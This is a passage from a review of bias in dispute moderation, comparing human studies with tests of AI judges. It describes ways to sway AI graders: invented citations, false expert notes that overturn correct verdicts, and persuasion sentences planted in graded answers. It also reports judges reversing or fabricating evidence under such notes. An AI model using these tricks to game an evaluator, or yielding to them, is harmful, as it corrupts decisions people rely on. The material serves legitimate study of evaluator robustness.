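Li and colleagues think two causes work together. People assume that the party with more resources and control is more reliable, and moderators with little time or checkable evidence rely on that assumption instead of the arguments. Li and colleagues connect the first cause to system justification theory, which holds that people tend to defend existing social arrangements, and the second to the peripheral route to persuasion. Together, the two causes would explain why a threat might sound official when it comes from a merchant and emotional when it comes from a consumer.

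The experiment does not test this explanation against others. Merchants on Dianping have more power than consumers, but they also write second and can answer the complaint. In the interviews, moderators said they usually began with the consumer's points and checked whether the merchant had answered each one. A merchant could do well under that method even if moderators did not defer to power. To separate the effect of power from the effect of replying second, a tester could attribute the same statements to parties with equal power, or let the consumer reply to the merchant.

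Personal experience and values also affected the verdicts. Two moderators disagreed about whether a hotel should have offered a pick-up service. One thought it should, because hotels he had stayed in usually did. One moderator thought the consumers' reviews should stay up because others could learn from them, while another wanted reviews to stick to facts. Opinions of AI also differed, with one advised moderator relying on it in daily work and another thinking it sometimes made things up.

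Li and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one kind of dispute on one Chinese platform, with participants all from China. They did not measure how much the moderators knew about AI. They also point out that a real model might write with more authority than their researchers did, which could strengthen a bias, or contradict itself and lose the moderators' trust. Real advice can also be wrong in ways theirs was not. A model that reads the merchant's empty link might recommend the merchant because of it, whereas the recommendations in the Dianping study stayed the same whatever the edit.

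## Authority citations

The link in the Dianping experiment led nowhere, and the results cannot show whether moderators responded to the link or to the extra words. An empty link is also only one kind of authority citation. The bakery owner could instead say that a food inspector with twenty years' experience agrees with him, or quote a numbered rule, either a real one that the reviewer can look up or one he made up.

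A tester should separately vary the source's credentials, whether the reference can be checked, and whether the cited source exists. A reviewer can't repeat an inspector's reasoning but can read a genuine rule, and may mistake an invented rule for a real one if they don't look it up. A result for one of these is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### Credentials and difficult testimony

In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed mock jurors a video of a trial in which two scientists testified about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs could have caused the plaintiff's illness. They made four versions, varying whether an expert's credentials were strong or modest and whether the testimony was simple or complex. Strong credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was complex. When it was simple, jurors relied mainly on what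 the expert said.

This fits the two-route account of persuasion. In the experiment on final-year exams, students with little at stake lacked a motive to think about the arguments. Jurors who cannot follow a scientist may have the motive but not the ability, and they too rely on the source. A novice can sometimes reasonably defer to a better-qualified expert, so the result doesn't prove that the jurors were wrong to do so. To show an error, the experimenters would have needed a case with a known answer, or credentials with no bearing on the question.

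In *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) found that motivation does not always remove the effect of a source's credibility. Participants read a description of a new telephone answering machine, supposedly from either *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, or sales staff at Kmart, a discount chain. The description made a strong, weak or ambiguous case for the machine, and the experimenters told only some participants that their opinions would matter.

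Participants who thought the task unimportant relied on the source of the product description. Those who thought it important also considered the description itself, and when it clearly contradicted what the source would lead them to expect, the source no longer affected their judgment. When the description was ambiguous, the source still influenced them, partly because they judged the same features more favorably when the credible source had described them.

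A moderator in a contested dispute is in a similar position, because the statements are usually ambiguous. If an inspector's name makes the owner's account of the order form seem more plausible, the moderator may write a long and sincere explanation about the form without realizing that the name mattered. Asking the moderator to think more carefully would then not be enough. But the participants judged a product with no opponent to point out weaknesses in the description, so the effect could be smaller when a moderator reads both sides.

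### Invented precedents in a court order

Courts have more reason than most moderators to check citations, and lawyers can look up a published case in minutes. But in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case in Georgia, a trial judge signed an order that relied on two cases that did not exist. The wife had asked the court to reopen the divorce, arguing that she had not received proper notice of it. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order denying her request. On appeal, the husband's side defended the order with a brief that contained more invented cases.

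The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. It suspected that generative AI had produced the false citations. A language model can write a case name, court and volume number in the correct form for a case that doesn't exist, so a well-formed citation is now weaker evidence that somebody has done the research.

The case shows that invented citations can pass through an adversarial process and end up in a judge's signed order. It does not show that the citations changed the result, because the judge might have refused the request anyway. To measure their effect, a tester would need judges to decide the same request with and without the invented citations. One case also cannot show how often this happens, since invented citations become known only when someone checks them.

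The way the order was written may have mattered as much as the citations. A first draft may shape what the person signs, as with an AI-drafted arbitration award. A platform that lets a merchant propose the wording of a decision would create the same problem.

### Early results on language models

The first tests of LLM judges suggested that the judges trusted references too much. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that adding fake references to answers swayed both people and models. Ye and colleagues then included susceptibility to invented citations among the twelve biases in their benchmark. The table compares how often their judges kept a verdict after such citations were added with how often they repeated a verdict when nothing had changed.

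| Judge | Same verdict with invented citation | Same verdict on a plain repeat |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 66.2% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 92.5% |
| GLM-4 | 79.6% | 88.4% |
| Claude-3.5 | 86.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 77.9% | 90.4% |

ChatGPT's verdicts changed far more often with a citation than by chance, while GPT-4-Turbo's changed about as often as by chance. The comparison is approximate because the two columns cover different numbers of items, and the mismatched citations in the released data may have affected some judges' verdicts.

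Ye and colleagues describe authority bias as giving too much credibility to authority figures, and report that judges openly favored answers with citations. But the rates in the table count verdicts that moved away from the citation the same as those that moved toward it, so they don't show how many of these judges trusted the citations and how many distrusted them.

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models contentious questions together with real web pages that argued for opposite answers, and looked at which page's answer the models adopted. The models largely ignored whether a page had scientific references or a neutral tone, which people tend to value, and depended much more on how relevant the page was to the question.

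The two kinds of result may be compatible. A reference is a small part of a long web page, but an invented citation at the end of a short answer may be the most noticeable difference between two similar answers. Choosing an answer from web pages is also a different task from judging which of two answers is better. Both sets of models are now about two years old, and later evidence suggests a different conclusion.

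### Newer judges turn away from invented citations

Lukassen and colleagues repeated the citation test in October 2026, again using a language model to invent sources to match each answer. The sources took three forms: a book with an author, year and page number; a web address; and a quotation from a famous politician or scientist. One item asked for the last step in raising a young bird, and the answer was that the bird leaves its nest. For this answer, the model invented a book about "avian life" and a similar statement by Nelson Mandela, supposedly from a 1994 interview.

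Each judge saw the 150 items twice, once with the citations on the worse answer and once with them on the better one. The table gives the share of verdicts for the better answer. The last column shows how often, across both placements, the judge chose the answer with the citations. It would be 50% if the citations had no effect.

| Judge | No citation | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer | Chose cited answer (approx.) |
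|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% | 37% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% | 22% |
| Median typed decision model | 66% | 81% | 41% | 30% |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, still favored the cited answer. GPT-4o avoided it, which suggests at least some of the changed verdicts in its 2024 result were also moves away from the cited answer. The five LLM judges from 2026 avoided the cited answer more strongly than the typical typed decision model. Their median accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 31% when it was on the better one.

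GPT-6.1 Sol chose the uncited answer five times out of six, but across the two placements it still chose the better answer about 60% of the time, almost the same as without citations. A tester who mixed the placements and measured only accuracy would have missed this bias. For the median 2026 LLM judge, the same average falls from 67% to 60%, a modest loss that hides most of the effect.

With the citation on the better answer, the effect exceeded chance by 26 to 35 verdicts per 100 for the five 2026 LLM judges, and all five met the 5-point standard for a bias. With the citation on the worse answer, the excess was 32 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9 to 14 for the others, and only three of the five clearly met the standard. One reason for the difference is that a judge that already prefers the uncited answer has no verdict to change.

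Sending uncertain verdicts to a second reviewer would miss some of these errors, because adding a citation to the better answer also flipped verdicts that typed decision models had given with high confidence.

The form of the citation made some difference. With the citation on the better answer, the median 2026 LLM judge kept 69% of its verdicts when the source was a web address, 60% when it was a book and 59% when it was a quotation. The typed decision models also reacted most to quotations. Ye and colleagues also found that web addresses had the smallest effect, which they attributed to web addresses being short and familiar to the models. Quotations may have the largest effect because they add the most text, or because readers can easily see when the person quoted is an unlikely authority on the subject, such as Mandela on birds.

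### Distrust as bias or good sense

A judge that marks down an answer for citing an invented source may be behaving sensibly. Someone who makes up a book is less trustworthy than someone who cites nothing, and the false reference is itself a defect in the answer. The same applies in a dispute. Suppose 2% of correct statements and 6% of incorrect ones contain an invented source. The likelihood ratio is 2 ÷ 6, or one third, so a moderator who otherwise thinks the two sides equally likely to be right should lower the probability that the citing party is right to 25%.

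In the test itself, the citations carried no such information, because the experimenters added the same kinds of citation to better and worse answers equally often, a ratio of 1. A judge that always ignored the citations would have done better than one that usually avoided answers containing them. But the judges could not know how the experimenters had placed the citations, and a habit that reduced accuracy in the test might improve it when real authors supply the citations. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether the habit reflects bias or sound judgment.

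The results are also compatible with three different mechanisms:

- The judge recognizes that the source is invented, or suspects it, and trusts the answer less.
- The judge finds the citation irrelevant. A book reference adds nothing to the statement that a bird leaves its nest, and the instructions asked for relevant and helpful answers.
- The judge dislikes added text in general, and would react in the same way to any sentence in parentheses.

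There is some evidence for the third. The same five LLM judges also turned against a better answer when it contained redundant padding, with an excess of 10–19 verdicts per 100. This was smaller than the citation effect, although the padding test used maths and science questions with clearer differences between the answers. Adding a sentence to the prompt does not fully explain the result, because the note describing an assistant as a software engineer had an excess of no more than 2 per 100 for these judges. However, that note came after both answers, and a sentence within one answer might seem more like a fault in it.

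A test with real citations could separate the mechanisms. Each answer would need four versions of about the same length:

1. a real source that supports the answer;
2. a real source on the same topic that does not support it;
3. an invented source in the same form;
4. a neutral remark in parentheses.

The tester would attach each version to the better and the worse answer in turn. If judges penalized only the invented source, they would probably be detecting it. If they penalized the supporting source and the invented one equally, that would mean they disliked citations, genuine or not. If the neutral remark also had the same effect, the problem would not be authority. A judge that uses real citations well should favor the supporting source over both the unrelated and the invented one.

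The real sources should include obscure ones. A model may recognize a famous book from its training data but be unable to tell a little-known article from an invented one, and it is unlikely to know the rules of a small platform. If a judge distrusts every source it does not recognize, a merchant who correctly cites such a rule could lose, even though opening a page would have confirmed it. The tester should therefore run the test both with and without giving the judge access to the sources. Distrust without access might be reasonable caution, but a judge that still rejects a rule after reading it has made an error.

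The result would matter in practice because the two biases call for opposite precautions. A platform using judges like GPT-3.5 Turbo would warn them not to favor an argument just because it includes references. The same warning could increase a newer judge's bias against a merchant who cites a genuine rule.

### Verdicts attributed to an expert

Newer models do not distrust every kind of authority. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that had to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as moving records between databases or fixing a software fault. The judges had the full record of the agent's work and could run code, query databases and inspect files themselves.

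Each judge first decided a case three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident of a result that contradicted that verdict. Automatic checks established whether the agent had really succeeded, so the researchers could count how many correct verdicts the false note overturned.

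The note overturned some correct verdicts in every combination of the four models and five sets of tasks, and as many as 40% in the worst combination. In one example without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 database rows had arrived and scored the work 0.99. With the note, it confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the work 0.70 and failed it. Even a mild remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work flipped about one in ten correct verdicts.

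Some of these flips could be due to chance. If a judge gets a case right in 80% of single attempts, the majority of three attempts will still be wrong about 10% of the time, even without a note. The figure for the mild remark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often two sets of three attempts, both without a note, give different majorities. Chance is a much less likely explanation for rates near 40%.

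The study also separated the source's credentials from what the source claimed. In this part, one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked which errors from a fixed list appeared in a failed piece of work. The researchers counted how many more errors it marked after reading different notes:

- A note asserting that an error was present had much more effect than one asking the judge to check for it.
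- The effect was largest when the note named a domain expert and smallest when it named an earlier LLM judge, but every source had a substantial effect if it asserted something.
- Certain wording had more effect than hesitant wording, with a steady decline from "definitely" to "might".
- A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

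For this model, the expert's title seems to have strengthened a claim but had little effect without one. A title may work differently when it describes the author of the text being judged. In the earlier tests of silent influence, labeling an answer's author an "expert" shifted GPT-4o's choices, even though no claim about the answer accompanied the label.

This helps explain how models can avoid an answer that cites an invented book but still yield to an invented expert. The book supports an answer the judge is meant to assess, while the expert's note gives the judge a conclusion. The note also usually came with the judge's instructions, so it seemed to come from whoever set the task and not from the agent under review. When Brown and colleagues moved the note into the middle of the agent's record, its effect fell by about half. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so this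 explanation is likely but untested.

For a platform, the closest parallel is a line above the dispute saying that a specialist has already ruled for the merchant. A citation inside the merchant's own statement is less similar. The platform should be especially careful with notes that report a failure, because the researchers found that in four of the five sets of tasks, a false report of failure changed more correct verdicts to wrong ones than a false report of success did.

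Whether following such a note is an error depends on what else the judge knows. A confident review by a real expert is normally good evidence, and the judge had no reason to think this one was false. But the judge that had counted all 200 rows had direct evidence on the disputed point, and nothing in the note was a reason to doubt its count.

Across the five sets of tasks, Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 18% of its correct verdicts and 30% of its incorrect ones when a note contradicted them, so it did not follow the notes blindly. At those rates, if it was right in 80 cases out of 100 and a note contradicted every verdict, it would lose about 14 correct verdicts and gain 6, for a net loss of 8. A real expert would do less harm, because an expert who is usually right would contradict the judge mainly when the judge was wrong.

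Brown and colleagues call the main mechanism over-trust. The judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion in its own words and then reverses it to agree with the expert. They found this in 75% of the harmful flips by Claude Opus 4.7 and 67% of those by Sonnet 4.6. The two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, more often stopped investigating early or made up evidence for the note's conclusion.

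The records of each judge's tool use are good evidence that it had the relevant facts, but there is weaker evidence about why it ignored them. A panel of three language models sorted the flips by comparing the judge's records with and without the note. Opus 4.7 was on the panel and settled three-way disagreements, so it classified some of its own mistakes. The classification also relies on what the judges wrote, and models often don't mention the cue that influenced them. "Deference" describes the pattern well but does not establish an internal motive.

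The researchers also suggest that longer investigation makes the two Claude models easier to sway, because these models changed more correct verdicts in cases where they took more steps. The correlations were weak (0.21 and 0.23), and case difficulty might explain them, since harder cases might both take longer and leave more room for doubt. For the two open-weight models, the correlations were negative. To test whether longer investigation has this effect, a researcher would have to vary how long the judge could investigate the same case.

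### Expert, referent and legitimate roles

Authority can also affect a decision that several models reach together. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave one of two models an authoritative role and the other the role "General Public". The models discussed a pair of texts for 12 turns, and each scored both to show which it preferred. The researchers chose a task without a definite right answer so that the models would not agree merely because one was correct.

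The roles represented three of the bases of power from the theory behind the Dianping experiment: legitimate power, based on position (Judge, Foreman and Management); referent power, based on respect (Supervisor, Leader and Mentor); and expert power (Specialist, Expert and Attorney). Some roles fit more than one group, since a supervisor has a formal position and a judge has specialist knowledge.

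The researchers recorded the authoritative model's preference after its first turn, then measured how often the other model shared that preference before and after hearing from the authority. They conclude that expert and referent roles had more influence than legitimate ones. The table shows the average rise in agreement for each role between turns 1 and 4, in percentage points, calculated from their published rates. The two sets of texts are FairEval, with 80 pairs, and Topical-Chat, with 60.

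| Model and texts | Legitimate | Referent | Expert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, FairEval | 1.6 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | 10.0 | 18.3 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 10.4 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 10.6 | 9.4 | 8.3 |

The conclusion fits GPT-4o but not DeepSeek R1. On Topical-Chat, DeepSeek's agreement rose most with legitimate roles. Its agreement with the expert roles started above 90% on average and reached 100%, so it had little room to rise. One pair of texts changes a role's agreement rate by more than a point, so the smaller differences between the groups could also be due to chance.

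Agreement can rise simply because two models talk, and it rose by 3–8 points over the same turns when both were labelled "General Public" and no authority was involved. In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues took these conversations, changed only the second speaker's label, for example to Judge, and asked the models for their scores again.

The proposed mechanism is that authoritative models hold their position while ordinary ones give way. With GPT-4o on FairEval, the second speaker initially agreed with the first 91% of the time when both were labelled "General Public". Agreement fell to 54% when the second speaker was labelled Judge, 65% for Expert and 74% for Mentor. The second model seemed less likely to follow the first when it had an authoritative role, so the first had to change its position for the two to agree.

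Ties may also explain part of this drop. In the first experiment, GPT-4o in an authoritative role gave both texts the same score in 12–45% of cases. A tie counts as disagreement with a speaker who prefers one text, so a model that avoids taking sides can look independent. When the authority was neutral, the other model did not follow it, and agreement fell after the first turn. Agreement rose when the authority took a clear position. Similarly, an expert's name had little effect without an assertion.

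DeepSeek R1 rarely gave ties, so it is a better test of the proposed mechanism, but its results were mixed. On FairEval, initial agreement was 94% between two "General Public" models and 80–88% when the second had an authoritative role. On Topical-Chat, agreement was 87% without an authoritative role and 85–92% with one, so these roles did not make DeepSeek noticeably more likely to hold its own position there.

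## Claimed consensus

Other people's opinions may influence a moderator's verdict even when nobody claims authority. The bakery owner may write that everyone finds him punctual, the platform may show that 14 reviewers have already backed him, or two colleagues on a panel may side with him before the moderator has spoken.

The owner's claim that unnamed people agree deserves almost no trust. A platform's vote count deserves more, because it records real votes if the platform is honest, though later voters may have copied earlier ones. Colleagues have read both statements, and the moderator can ask for their reasons, but they can also make a dissenter uncomfortable, which the owner's unnamed supporters can hardly do.

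*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two reasons people follow a group: they treat what others say as evidence about the facts (informational influence), or they go along to meet others' expectations (normative influence). In the experiment, students compared the lengths of lines while other people seemed to give wrong answers. Students made fewer errors when they answered anonymously from separate booths than when they answered face to face. They still made more errors than students who judged alone, so the wish to fit in was probably not the only cause.

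### Groups that are plainly wrong

Deutsch and Gerard adapted their task from Solomon Asch, whose experiments in the 1950s placed one student in a group of six to eight people who were secretly working with Asch. Each person had to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. In some rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. *The power of social influence*, by Franzen and Mader, reports that Asch's 123 students gave wrong answers in 36.8% of these rounds. It also cites an analysis of 44 close replications, which found an average of 25%.

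Franzen and Mader's 2023 replication of Asch's conformity experiment had 210 participants, each in a group with five of the researchers' helpers. Participants gave wrong answers 33% of the time, or 25% when the researchers paid for correct ones. Intelligence and self-esteem had no convincing relation to conformity, so a platform could not easily select moderators who resist it. In PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (2023), Franzen and Mader note that their participants were students and the payments were small.

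Payment can weaken or strengthen a group's influence. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people identified figures they had briefly seen, after two of the experimenters' helpers had given wrong answers. When the task was easy, a reward for accuracy cut errors from about a third to 15%. When it was hard, the reward made people follow the helpers more. In another experiment, 391 people answered trivia questions online while seeing the most popular answer, and payment made them more likely to choose it.

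Informational influence would explain this pattern, since someone who wants to be right but cannot tell the answer has good reason to consult other people's opinions. The two-route account of persuasion suggests that moderators with more at stake will rely less on cues. But in a dispute that nobody can settle from the statements, higher stakes might lead them to follow a majority more. The evidence is thin, since Baron and colleagues divided their 90 participants among four conditions.

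Asch's setting resembles a panel whose members vote aloud in turn, but his participants could see the right answer, and nobody argued for any of the lines. Political opinions are somewhat closer to a contested dispute, and Franzen and Mader found a conformity rate of 38% for them. In an earlier experiment by Crutchfield, 58% of people under group pressure agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 19% of those who answered alone. The groups had only 50 and 40 members, and neither heard arguments from both sides.

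### Applause and a planted vote

Hearing strangers approve of a speech can make it more persuasive. Axsom, Yates and Chaiken (1987), in *Audience Response as a Heuristic Cue in Persuasion*, played students a recorded speech about using probation instead of prison. The researchers varied the quality of the arguments, the enthusiasm of the audience on the recording and how much the issue mattered to the listeners. Less involved listeners were more persuaded when the audience was enthusiastic, while more involved listeners responded mainly to the arguments.

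Platform moderators often resemble the less involved listeners. But these students, like those in the exam experiment, heard only one side. Applause for the owner might have less influence once the customer has pointed out that the people clapping are the owner's friends.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested the effect of a visible vote count on a real news site, where users voted comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments one fake upvote, one fake downvote or no fake vote. The first person to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it had a fake upvote, and these comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect on ratings, because other users corrected them with upvotes.

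This is strong evidence that early votes can influence later ones, because the fake votes were assigned to comments at random. But users rated one comment at a time, could skip any of them, and may have voted for what they liked instead of what they thought was true. In a dispute, a vote for the merchant is also a vote against the customer, so it is unclear whether later reviewers would follow it, as users did with the upvotes, or correct it, as users did with the downvotes.

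None of these experiments tested a party's own claim that others supported it. The Dianping experiment did, and moderators without advice shifted slightly toward the merchant, but the effect was just short of statistical significance.

### AI judges and a majority of 60 to 90%

Lukassen and colleagues showed judges two answers followed by a claim that 60, 70, 80 or 90% of people preferred the worse one. The instructions told judges to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names, but did not mention popularity.

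The table shows how many verdicts per 100 changed beyond chance. The last column gives the same figure for the neutral note about a software engineer.

| Judge | Type | Claimed majority | 95% interval | Neutral note |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clef | Typed decision model | 27 | 23 to 31 | 2 |
| Perplexity Decider | Typed decision model | 26 | 22 to 30 | 2 |
| Jev | Typed decision model | 20 | 16 to 24 | 3 |
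| Kev 4B | Typed decision model | 19 | 16 to 22 | 5 |
| Clef Flash | Typed decision model | 12 | 9 to 15 | 5 |
| D1 | Typed decision model | 7 | 5 to 9 | 5 |
| Tev1 4B | Typed decision model | 4 | 3 to 6 | 5 |
| Solar Decide | Typed decision model | 3 | 0 to 6 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LLM judge | 6 | 4 to 9 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | LLM judge | 6 | 3 to 9 | −1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | LLM judge | 5 | 4 to 7 | 2 |
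| Claude Haiku 5.5 | LLM judge | 3 | 1 to 6 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | LLM judge | 1 | 0 to 2 | 1 |

The first five typed decision models met the 5-point standard for a bias, and none of the 2026 LLM judges did. Of these judges, only GPT-6.1 Sol was clearly below the standard. The intervals for the other four include 5, so their results are unclear. With a margin of 2 points, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B would also have counted as biased. Tev1 changed no more verdicts with the claimed majority than with the neutral note, so its small effect may come from the extra sentence. Of the two older LLM judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 15 verdicts per 100 beyond chance and GPT-4o changed 3.

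The 2026 LLM judges tended to avoid answers with invented citations, but a claimed majority moved them slightly toward the answer it favored, which gained a median of 7 percentage points. Larger claimed majorities had more effect. The median typed decision model changed 13 verdicts per 100 when the claimed majority was 60% and 20 when it was 90%. For the median 2026 LLM judge, the figures were 7 and 11, including about 4 that would have changed on a plain repeat.

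Following the majority could be reasonable, because the test included role play and other open requests, where the better answer is largely the one people prefer. For those requests, a true report that 90% of people preferred the other answer would be strong evidence. But the sentence left out who had asked them and how many had replied. In the bakery dispute, a majority's preference is also weaker evidence of when the cake was ready.

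### One base model, three judges

Clef and Perplexity Decider are decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B, a model trained to write text. Qwen changed 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, compared with 27 and 26 for the decision models (p < 0.001). Qwen's random changes hide a little of its bias, but correcting for them would raise its figure only to about 7.

Because all three judges share a base model, differences in the original training text are unlikely to explain the gap. The conversion into a decision model, or the way of asking, seems to have made these judges more sensitive to the claim. The comparison cannot separate four changes that came together:

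- The developers trained the decision models further to make decisions.
- The request had a typed format with fixed options.
- The decision models did not write an explanation first.
- The verdict came from a probability instead of written text.

The missing explanation is a plausible cause, because writing one gives a judge a chance to dismiss the claim before choosing. But the claim had little effect on Tev1 and D1, which also write no explanation.

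Clef's response depended heavily on the format. When Lukassen and colleagues put the question, the two answers and the majority claim in separate labelled fields, Clef changed only 7 verdicts per 100. When they also asked about helpfulness, accuracy and four other criteria one at a time, it changed 4. Perplexity Decider still changed 20 and 21 in these two formats, so the format cannot explain most of its response. Tev1 changed more verdicts, going from 4 to 9 with the labelled fields and 12 with the added criteria. A platform that tests its moderator in one format and uses it in another could therefore badly misjudge how much majority claims sway its verdicts.

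To separate the causes, an experimenter could ask Qwen for a verdict without an explanation and record the probability it assigns to each option. If its bias rose to the level of the decision models, further training would not be needed to explain the difference. Otherwise, the training would be a more likely cause.

A single opinion may sway a judgment without a claimed majority. Lukassen and colleagues cite a test by Hu and colleagues in which one observer's opinion changed 12.1% of Jev's decisions, while two unrelated sentences changed 4.6%.

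### Majority appeals in the text being judged

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, came closer to testing a party's own claim, because they put the claim inside the text being assessed. They had GPT-4o write incorrect solutions to maths problems from six datasets. They then added a sentence that used one of seven persuasion techniques and asked LLM judges to score each solution from 0 to 5. The sentences that appealed to a majority all said that 93% of people agreed with the solution or would rate it highly.

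The main results cover four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Qwen 2.5), for a total of 24 combinations of judge and question set. The last column averages the published changes over all 24.

| Technique | Point of the added sentence | Combinations with a higher score | Average change |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Consistency | The judge has given similar solutions high marks | 22 | +3.2% |
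| Reciprocity | The writer's effort deserves fair treatment in return | 23 | +2.2% |
| Identity | A logical model should agree with this reasoning | 20 | +1.8% |
| Authority | A maths expert has checked the solution | 18 | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The judge is clever enough to see the point | 16 | +0.4% |
| Majority | 93% of people agree | 11 | −0.7% |
| Pity | The writer did their best in difficult circumstances | 7 | −1.0% |

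Majority appeals provide little support for Hwang and colleagues' conclusion that all the judges they tested are open to persuasion. The majority appeal raised scores in 11 of 24 combinations, and a sentence with no effect would do so in about 12 by chance. The average gain in those 11 was only 1.4%. GPT-4o lowered its scores in all six question sets, by 4.5% on average, a larger drop than for any other technique.

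GPT-4o may have treated a solution's claim of popularity as a reason to doubt it. That would help in this test, because every solution was wrong, but the test cannot show whether a correct solution that truthfully mentioned its support would also lose marks. The experiment also had no control that added a neutral sentence, so some of the gains from the other techniques may come from the added text itself.

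In a smaller test, Qwen 2.5 14B compared two solutions to each of 100 problems, in both orders. With no persuasion, the first solution won 36% of comparisons, the second won 41%, and the rest were ties. After the researchers added a majority appeal to the first solution, it won 41% and the second won 42%. The appeal narrowed the gap by 4 points, mostly by reducing ties, but with 100 problems the change could easily be due to chance. This test is the nearest parallel to a two-sided dispute, although the judge compared calculations instead of conflicting accounts.

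Majority appeals had more effect when combined with an expert's approval. For the same Qwen model, the two together raised scores by 4.4–9.5%, depending on the question set, while neither alone raised them by more than 2.2%. A merchant who claims support from both the rules and the public might therefore gain more than separate tests of the two cues would suggest. Again, there was no control with two neutral sentences.

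The newest of the 14 judges in the full study was GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. That model gave equal or lower scores after majority appeals in all six question sets. Lukassen and colleagues have since tested 2026 judges on claimed majorities, but not on appeals to consistency or reciprocity, which raised scores most often in the earlier study. They also put the sentence claiming a majority after both answers, so it resembled a note from the platform more than a party's own claim.

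### Varying the majority

The effect of a majority may depend on its size, who reports it, and whether its members judged independently. A tester should vary these separately and have the majority support each side in turn.

To test the effect of group size, the tester should state how many people voted as well as what percentage agreed. If each voter judges independently and is right 60% of the time, a 60–40 vote is much stronger evidence than a 9–1 vote, because the winning side leads by 20 people instead of 8. A moderator who looks only at the percentage would treat the 9–1 vote as stronger. Small groups are also worth testing, because Asch reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) that people made errors 13.6% of the time against two opponents and 31.8% against three, while larger groups added little.

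The tester can check whether it matters who reports the majority by attributing the same count to the owner, the platform or a fellow moderator. GPT-4o's results suggest that it may. A majority claim after both answers produced no net shift in its choices, but one inside a solution lowered that solution's score. The two studies used different tasks and versions of the model, so only a direct comparison could show whether the reporter made the difference. With human panels, the tester should also vary whether colleagues will see the moderator's answer. If the majority has less influence when the answer is secret, some of its effect probably comes from the wish to fit in.

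To test whether a moderator considers independence, one version of a dispute could say "Nine of ten reviewers backed the bakery, each voting before seeing the others' votes." The other version could end with "each voting after seeing the earlier votes." A careful moderator should usually give more weight to the first. If both versions have the same effect, the moderator is probably counting votes without considering whether they were independent.

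People who vote separately can still make the same mistake if they read the same statements, so their votes are not fully independent. For example, a misleading citation could sway many of Taobao's jurors. AI judges on a panel may also share training data. To test for shared mistakes, the tester could say either that the ten reviewers read the same two statements or that each spoke to a different witness.

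## Statement order

People and models sometimes reach a different verdict when they read the same two statements in the opposite order, for example with the bakery owner's reply above the complaint instead of below it. Unlike an authority citation or a claimed majority, a change of order adds no words to the dispute. If the platform chooses the order without regard to who is right, the order is no evidence for either side. An order effect is called a primacy effect if it favors the side that comes first and a recency effect if it favors the side that comes last.

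The direction of the order effect matters because procedures usually fix the order. Many platforms show the complaint first, and the prosecution usually opens a criminal trial. Primacy would then help the complaining side in every case, while recency would help the side that answers. On Dianping, moderators without advice leaned slightly more toward the merchant when his reply came first, which would suggest primacy, but the result fell just short of statistical significance.

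### Mock trials

Miller and Campbell (1959), in *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements*, rearranged material from a damages suit into one block for the plaintiff's case and one for the defendant's. They varied the delay between the blocks and the delay before participants gave their judgments.

| Time between the two sides | Time before judgment | Result |
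|---|---|---|
| None | None | No clear order effect |
| None | One week | Primacy |
| One week | None | Recency |
| One week | One week | No clear order effect |

Forgetting could explain the pattern, because memory fades quickly at first and then more slowly. After a week's gap between the two sides, the second is fresh and the first has largely faded. If the two sides are presented together and judged a week later, neither is fresh, so any lasting advantage from being first can show. But in the experiment on final-year exams, recall was almost unrelated to agreement, so forgetting may not be the whole explanation.

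The first row describes a crowd reviewer who reads two short statements and votes at once. The second roughly describes an arbitrator who hears both sides in one day and writes the award weeks later. The third roughly describes a hearing that is adjourned between the two sides' cases.

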